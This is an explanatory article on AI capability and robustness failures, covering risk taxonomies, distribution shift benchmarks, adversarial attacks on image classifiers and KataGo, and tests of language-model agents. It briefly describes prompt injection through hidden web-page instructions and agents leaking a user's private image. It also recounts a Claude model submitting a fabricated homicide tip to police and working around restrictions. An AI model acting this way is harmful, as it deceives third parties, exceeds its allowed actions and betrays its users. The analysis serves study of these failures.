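# Lack of capability or robustness as a category of AI failure and risk

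## What the category covers and how risk frameworks define it

Lack of capability or robustness, as a category of AI risk, covers the harm that AI systems cause when they cannot do what people use them for, or can do it only in familiar conditions. Usually nobody intends the harm. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among documented failures an AI system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A traveller who relies on such an answer when booking can lose money, although nobody attacked the system and its reply read as fluently as any other.

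Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is keeping the same level of performance when circumstances change. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system fail. A system can be capable without being reliable or robust. For example, a translation program may be able to translate a contract perfectly, but be unreliable because it garbles one contract in fifty, and not robust because it garbles nearly all poorly scanned ones.

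### Subdomain 7.3 of the AI Risk Repository

The category takes its name from the AI Risk Repository, a public database kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) sort AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. This category is subdomain 7.3. Their short definition covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", with the most serious consequences in critical applications and in areas that require moral reasoning. Their longer note broadens this to any failure of an AI system to fulfil its intended purpose, and describes four situations in which this happens.

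The system may lack a skill the task requires, or have only a rudimentary version of it. Slattery and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital system that decides the order in which patients get treatment but cannot weigh principles such as justice, so its schedules are efficient but immoral.

An AI system may also meet conditions that its developers did not anticipate in training. It can then fail because the training data never taught the necessary skill, or because it learned the skill in a way that does not carry over to messier conditions. Bengio and colleagues include another example of this kind of failure, an image classifier that misreads a picture when the background lighting changes.

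AI systems sometimes fail because their input is noisy, invalid or adversarial. A dirty camera lens, for example, produces noisy input. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies adversarial input by hiding instructions in a website. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) then reads the page and acts against its user's wishes.

Finally, developers make mistakes, such as overlooking bugs, choosing an unsuitable algorithm or architecture, or leaving out a safeguard against uses they did not foresee. Slattery and colleagues name lab leaks and addictive products as possible results.

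The list mixes the circumstances of a failure (missing skill, unfamiliar conditions and disturbed input) with a cause (design error), so one failure can belong in two places. For example, a classifier may fail in changed light because its developers only collected photographs taken at noon. Addictive products fit the category poorly, since an app that hooks its users may be doing what its makers wanted. The note on missing skill also covers systems whose moral reasoning diverges from human values, which is close to subdomain 7.1, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

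Other subdomains also overlap with 7.3. The invented airline fare is false information (3.1), prompt injection exploits a security vulnerability (2.2), and a speech recogniser that fails on one accent performs unequally across groups (1.3). Slattery and colleagues do not present their domains as mutually exclusive.

The category comes from a synthesis of existing lists of AI risks, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. The research team gathered 17,288 records from searches and expert suggestions, read 91 texts in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 31, and the team extracted 1,725 risks from the combined 74 documents. They tried to code these risks with an existing taxonomy and revised it until it fitted, a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. The final taxonomy covered 1,506 of the risks, or 87%; the rest lacked detail or did not meet the team's definition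 of a risk.

A taxonomy built this way reflects the concerns expressed in risk frameworks. It does not show how likely or severe a failure is, because the team did not record either. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Whether a failure is labeled "7.3" depends on how the person labeling it interprets the paragraph that defines the category.

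### Official frameworks in the United States and Europe

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and makes one of them, "valid and reliable", the base for the others. Validity here means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The definitions of reliability and robustness given above follow ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard whose wording NIST uses. The chapter adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. By that measure, a delivery robot that halts safely in an unfamiliar street has shown some robustness, even if it doesn't complete the delivery.

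NIST's framework lists adversarial examples separately, under "secure and resilient", alongside data poisoning and model theft. This division suits organisations, which tend to have separate staff for quality and security. It is less natural technically, since a system that fails on an ordinary user's unusual photograph may also fail on an attacker's. In July 2026, NIST described a revised version of the framework as still in progress.

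The European Union has two instruments relevant to the category. One is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such providers.

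An appendix to the chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, among them ten "propensities", or tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways. "Lack of performance reliability" is one of the ten, beside discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent. It is absent from the four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
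- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The omission follows from the Code's definitions. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Unreliability can hardly be specific to those capabilities, because weak models are less reliable than strong ones.

The two can be reconciled, because a model good enough to run a laboratory or a power grid unattended will be given such work, and its remaining lapses then matter far more than the frequent blunders of a model that nobody would trust with it. This reading explains why the drafters put unreliability among the sources of risk. Such failures can also fall under the Code proper, because signatories must look for further systemic risks beyond the four, and the drafters tell them to consider major accidents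 and threats to critical infrastructure. Cheap or outdated models that fail at modest tasks remain outside the chapter.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or that banks use to score borrowers. Providers must keep accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at an appropriate level throughout the system's life. They must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and build the system to withstand errors and inconsistencies in its environment. Protection against adversarial inputs falls under cybersecurity, much as it does in the American scheme.

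These requirements are not yet binding. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also puts the law's full effect in 2028.

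Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so much depends on technical standards. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. These aim to prove that a network's output stays within set bounds for every input in a defined region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample of those inputs.

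### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* periodically reviews the science on general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It has defined this category differently in each edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treated it as a product safety issue, in which a product may fail because somebody gives it an impossible task, or because of faulty design or implementation or missing safety features. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), renamed the category "reliability issues" and divided it into invented facts, failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as inaccurate medical advice or outdated information about events.

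That edition also gave two causes, technical limits and people's misconceptions about what a system can do. The second places part of the failure with the user. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar examination, and some lawyers inferred from this one result that it was reliable enough to use in their practice. The model did substantially worse under other test conditions or when compared with people who had passed at the first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it without adequate checks faced professional consequences for its errors.

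In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use the term "reliability challenges" and add failures that could rarely arise in earlier systems. Agents misuse tools, for instance by sending a user's private image to an outside service, and groups of agents coordinate poorly. They conclude that systems have generally become more reliable, and that companies use them far more as a result, but that mistakes remain common on complex tasks and no combination of methods makes systems reliable enough for critical domains. Their conclusion rests on evidence up to December 2025.

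*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, cautions that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. A machine can perform exactly as required and still hurt people because the requirement was wrong, and it can also fail often without harming anyone.

The frameworks differ most in how they classify deliberate attacks and systems that competently pursue goals nobody wanted.

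| Framework | Name of the class | Adversarial input | Skilful pursuit of an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | Inside 7.3, overlapping with 2.2 | Separate subdomain, 7.1 |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient | No heading of its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Lack of performance reliability | Separate entry on removal of guardrails | Separate entries on misalignment |
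| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Cybersecurity | No heading of its own |
| Bengio and colleagues | Reliability challenges | Mainly under cyberattacks | Reliability for present systems, loss of control for extreme cases |

### The boundary with goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the standard demonstration, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left edge, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still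 ran and jumped expertly, but it generally passed the coin and continued to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In slides on the same work, they illustrate this by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

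The score alone may not separate the two. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which could look like a half-learned skill. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it, so it may have done slightly better only because it was better at dodging monsters and lava.

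Langosco and colleagues therefore propose a test that looks at the path τ the agent takes in the new setting, and compares two explanations of it. On the first, the agent is optimising some reward function R. On the second, it is a mere "device" d, which follows a rule that optimises nothing. Averaging over the candidates on each side gives two probabilities for the path:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

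D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over devices d

The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward and A(τ) is on average larger than D(τ). If D(τ) is larger, the behaviour looks undirected and the agent's skill has probably failed. The team calculated A(τ) and D(τ) explicitly for a small grid world, but in CoinRun they inferred the goal from where the agent went.

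*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or better prompting would get it to do the task well. Otherwise, the paper classes the error as a capability failure. The condition matters even for CoinRun, because the agent might not recognise a coin in a new place, which would seem to be a missing skill. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. This suggests that the skill was easy to learn, although the experiment changed the original training rather than lightly tuning the agent afterwards.

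The line is harder to see with language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before calculating a sum. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it asked what 6 was. The researchers classify this as goal misgeneralization and describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, although most users would call it a silly mistake.

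Researchers care about the distinction between incompetent and competent failure because they suspect that competent failure is more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. An experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this argument. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and accumulated penalties.

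That comparison holds only if a system that fails to act causes no harm. A car that freezes on a level crossing can cause serious harm, as can a triage program that overlooks a stroke. Bengio and colleagues cite medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses as documented harms from unreliable systems, and note that agents give people fewer chances to intervene. The argument from retained competence is right about the worst case, which becomes more severe as a system becomes more capable. It does not show that skilful systems with wrong goals will cause most of the harm, because that also depends on how often each kind of failure happens and on what people have entrusted to the system.

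### An unclear case: the false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, a made-up recollection of a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

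Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed with this one to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The tip does not obviously fit that explanation, because the model's instructions forbade logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions but, as Bot Mutiny notes, did not rule out forms.

The most plausible label for the case is a design oversight, which belongs to 7.3, because the people who set up the test left form submissions open on the live internet. The case could also be filed under 7.3 as a missing skill, since the model filled in the form fluently but failed to see that an invented witness statement can do harm. The condition that Shah and colleagues set counts against that reading. One more line in the instructions would probably have prevented the submission, and if so, the model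 had the necessary ability and did not apply it. That points towards 7.1, but there is little sign of a rival goal, since the assignment was to invent and perform a task on a random page. A coder who gave more weight to the invented statement could still choose 7.1, or 3.1 for false information, and the Repository's wording would support either choice.

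## Tests with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A single incident, such as the false tip in Philadelphia, leaves its cause open to interpretation. Experiments can narrow the cause down, because researchers decide what changes between training and use. They train a model f on data from one distribution, P, and test it on data from another, Q. The loss of accuracy is

gap(f) = accuracy of f on P − accuracy of f on Q

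where the accuracy on P comes from examples held back from training. If a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in quiet recordings like those it learned from, and 70% in a noisy café, the gap is 25 percentage points.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, warned that models can be confident in their errors on unfamiliar inputs, which adds to the risk from the performance gap itself. A speech system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Such errors can escape review, as in the paper's example of a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks it. The paper therefore sets two goals for a model that meets a new distribution. It should often perform well, which is all that most robustness benchmarks measure, and it should recognise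 when it is performing badly.

In principle, developers can estimate accuracy on Q without labelled examples from it if they assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. They weight each training example x by Q(x)/P(x). If noisy recordings make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the recordings in use, each one counts 50 times. When P and Q differ greatly, some weights become enormous and a handful of examples determines the estimate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also points out that nobody can test the assumption without labels from Q, so the estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. It is safer to collect labelled data from Q and measure accuracy directly.

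### Natural shifts

Many early tests used artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead assembles ten datasets in which the training and test data differ as they would in a real application. In one, the training and test photographs come from different wildlife cameras.

One of the ten, Camelyon17, tests whether a model can detect tumour in the centre of a small square of lymph-node tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which reuses the dataset, describes 302,436 training squares from three hospitals and 85,054 test squares from another. Half the squares in each set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. With standard training, Koh and colleagues got an average accuracy of 93.2% on held-back squares from the training hospitals and 70.3% on squares from the new one.

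The Camelyon17 figure is imprecise because results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital. That hospital's slides may also be harder to read, which the comparison does not control for. For four other datasets, Koh and colleagues controlled for difficulty by training a second model on a mixture of P and Q and testing both models on Q. The gap remained. In a task of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, the second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%.

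Koh and colleagues tried three training algorithms designed for distribution shift, but these did little to help. On Camelyon17, all three had lower average scores than standard training. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where models detect toxic language and are scored by their accuracy on the demographic group they do worst on. The best algorithm raised that score from 56% to 70%, still far below the overall average of 92.2%.

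For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which a real shift lowered accuracy and left out others on which it made little difference, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations. WILDS is therefore good evidence that ordinary shifts can seriously reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Effective robustness and the role of training data

A raw gap mixes robustness with general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two models. One scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two qualities, the team fitted a curve β through the scores of many standard models. The curve predicts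 a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness ρ is whatever the prediction leaves over:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on Q − β(accuracy of f on P)

Suppose standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test typically score 68% under shift, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. The first model, which scores 75% under shift, then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second, which scores 76%, has 76 − 80 = −4 points. Positive effective robustness isn't enough to make a training method worthwhile, because the method may raise it while lowering accuracy on both tests.

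Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and few models did much better than predicted. Techniques that protected models against artificial noise or blur often did nothing for natural shifts in the data. Training on more diverse data was the only technique that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories of image scored 2.1 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.23 points lower than predicted.

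CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, showed a larger effect. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the categories, without training on ImageNet's labels. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), this method closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts. When the researchers then trained a classifier on ImageNet using CLIP's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, which they equate to about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

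CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so later work tried to isolate the cause of its greater robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of training images as the cause, because discarding images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. It attributes the robustness to the diversity of the images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this view by finding that CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures lack the advantage, even though they also learn from captions. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions can help in their own right.

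*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) suggests that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to sketches came from diverse training data that already included many of them. When CLIP was trained only on natural photographs, its effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions fell much closer to that of an ordinary ImageNet model, for which sketches were unfamiliar. Its effective robustness on photographs barely changed. Training on diverse data is useful for classifying sketches, but the resulting robustness is weak evidence about how a model will handle inputs that are rare on the web.

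### Adversarial examples and defences

An attacker does not draw inputs from a fixed Q, but searches for the ones on which the model fails. Let x be an image with the correct label y, let θ be the model's parameters, and let L(θ, x, y) be its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the model misclassifies, where the alteration δ raises the loss and stays within a small bound:

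‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can usually still see what the picture shows.

The most durable defence has been adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates as a min-max problem:

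minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over training examples. For each image, the inner step looks for the alteration that raises the model's loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so the model trains against the worst alteration that a limited search finds. The search usually follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest.

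Many other defences worked only because they interfered with that search. For instance, a defence can make random changes to the input or insert a step with no useful gradient. A standard attack then fails to find the images that fool the model, although they still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and got round seven of them with attacks adapted to each kind of obstruction. The original evaluations had tested the defences against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it.

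Researchers now commonly test robustness with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with no settings to adjust. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, it found 98 models evaluated at ε = 8/255, none newer than 2024. RobustBench records each model's accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images, so *VanillaBench* compares that accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers.

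A high score under attack applies only to alterations within the tested bound. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which shifts in hue and saturation cut the accuracy of standard image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, which is no better than guessing. Such a shift can change many pixels by far more than 8 steps and still leave the object easy to recognise.

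### The KataGo experiments

Image classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures, so their weakness under attack might reflect limited capability. The board game Go offers a cleaner test because the best programs play far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of search steps, called visits, determines how thorough the search is.

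In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not see the network's parameters. The first attacker learned to make KataGo, which was playing without search, pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. When the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

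Training a new attacker against the patched version produced a more serious exploit. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described this kind of failure, in which a system is confidently wrong and gives no warning.

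The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

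KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. In the first, an attacker and KataGo trained against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained or retrained attackers won.

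| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
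| Nine rounds of training | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. The nine-round defence gave the best protection, and its final version beat every attacker from earlier rounds. Yet the separate attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute to win most games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program can learn to resist any fixed attack with little compute, but that the resistance does not extend to variations a human player would handle in the same way.

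Self-play may leave a program vulnerable to unfamiliar play, because a program that meets only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions. One remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this idea in a two-player fighting game. Two population methods produced players that were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

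In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Shin started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The match tested ordinary playing strength, and Shin needed a head start to win it, whereas the expert on Wang's team could give KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win with the ring.

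That contrast is the difference between average and worst-case performance. Average performance is the mean over the games a program usually plays. Self-play improved it enormously, and a rare type of position hardly affects it, however badly the program plays that position. Worst-case performance depends on the single most damaging opponent. The average is the right measure for a user who meets only ordinary opponents, but not when somebody profits from the system's failure and can repeat the same trick.

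Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and the game is itself adversarial, so a program that plays well should also resist attack. The failures of image classifiers also suggest that the problem is not limited to Go, although neither case gives a failure rate that one could apply to other systems.

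### Whether scale helps

Larger models and datasets help with natural shift mainly by raising accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test. This moves a model up the curve β and benefits users, even if effective robustness stays at zero. But most ImageNet models in use by 2022 still lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, and more data of the same kind does not lift a model above the curve. The CLIP experiments suggest that extra data lifts a model above it when the data adds kinds of images the training set would otherwise lack.

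Increasing scale brings less consistent gains against adversarial inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises a study of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. Larger models also tend to be more robust on ImageNet. For language models, the paper's review of earlier work finds no consistent improvement in robustness with size, although size reliably improves their ordinary performance.

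The Go experiments also measured the effect of another kind of scale, more computation at the time of use. Against the undefended KataGo, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so search alone is not a practical defence. Extra search helped more in versions that had also trained against attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the second team's summary, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo dropped from 65% to 27% when the program searched 16 times as much. After nine rounds of training, an eightfold increase in search cut the separate attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, though the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games against a program using much more search.

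It is unclear how far this carries over to language models that reason for longer before they answer. A Go program can compute the exact board position after each move it evaluates, but a language model deciding whether to trust a web page has no such simulator, and its extra reasoning may build on an initial misreading of the page.

### Shifts that nobody has built

A benchmark can only measure performance on a test distribution that someone has thought of and collected. Results on one distribution are a poor guide to results on another. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images. Averaging over many benchmarks does not solve this, because researchers build benchmarks for the shifts they can imagine, afford and label, and these are not a random sample of the shifts a system will encounter.

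Years of use may not reveal a weakness either. Amateurs and professionals had played and studied with the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones before their program found it. An automated search can therefore find failures that people have missed, but it needs a defined set of inputs to search. The rules of Go define such a set, as does a limit on how much an image's pixels can change. Nobody can list every possible road scene or customer request, so a system can pass every available test and still have an unknown failure rate on the inputs those tests leave out.

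## Tests of language models and agents

Language models accept any text, so nobody can list all their possible inputs, but testers can take a question that a model answers correctly and change something that should make no difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training on instructions did not remove the sensitivity. A format's performance with one model was a poor predictor of its performance with another, so a benchmark that uses one fixed format may favour some models by accident.

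*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Models scored lower even when only the numbers changed, whereas a pupil who has learned the method should do about as well with 17 apples as with 12.

Newer models have replaced the ones in those studies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran a similar test on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each task and calculated

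prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrased tasks / accuracy on original tasks, capped at 1

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9, the ratio of the second rate to the first. This ratio can fail to show instability, because an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed. The latest models generally did modestly better than older ones, but many still lost accuracy when only the wording changed. Most coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error.

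### Uneven abilities

Researchers call the abilities of current models "jagged" because a model can excel at one task and do poorly at another that looks no harder to a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) documents this in the agents that help with the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). An average of these figures would be of little use to a manager deciding which jobs to hand over.

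Models' uneven abilities come partly from how they are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show. A model may therefore be able to prove a difficult theorem but be poor at judging which questions are worth asking.

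The latest update from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes tasks that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

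The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. This is a narrow test because it uses one employer's standard, and a model that falls short can still save staff time if they check its work.

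### Long tasks and repeated attempts

An agent may need a hundred steps to plan a trip or repair a program. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. This improvement would raise its score on a benchmark of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but it more than doubles the agent's success rate on the whole task.

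The steps of a task are rarely independent in practice. Agents can notice and repair errors, and an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well on a 100-step task as one that gets 99.9% right the first time. But an agent can't take back a payment or recover a file that has no backup. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may also repeat the mistake at every later step, and it can miss the mistake when checking its work because it is still relying on the misreading.

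A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent tries, but has only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. In general, if p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of success in all k is pᵏ. The chance of at least one success is the useful measure for a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, while an airline that needs its agent to handle eight refund requests correctly should look at the chance of success in all eight.

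Both figures assume that every task has the same 90% chance of success. Another agent might solve the same nine of ten tasks every time and always fail the tenth. Its average score would also be 90%, but its users could learn which task not to give it. Evaluators can tell the two agents apart only by running the same tasks repeatedly.

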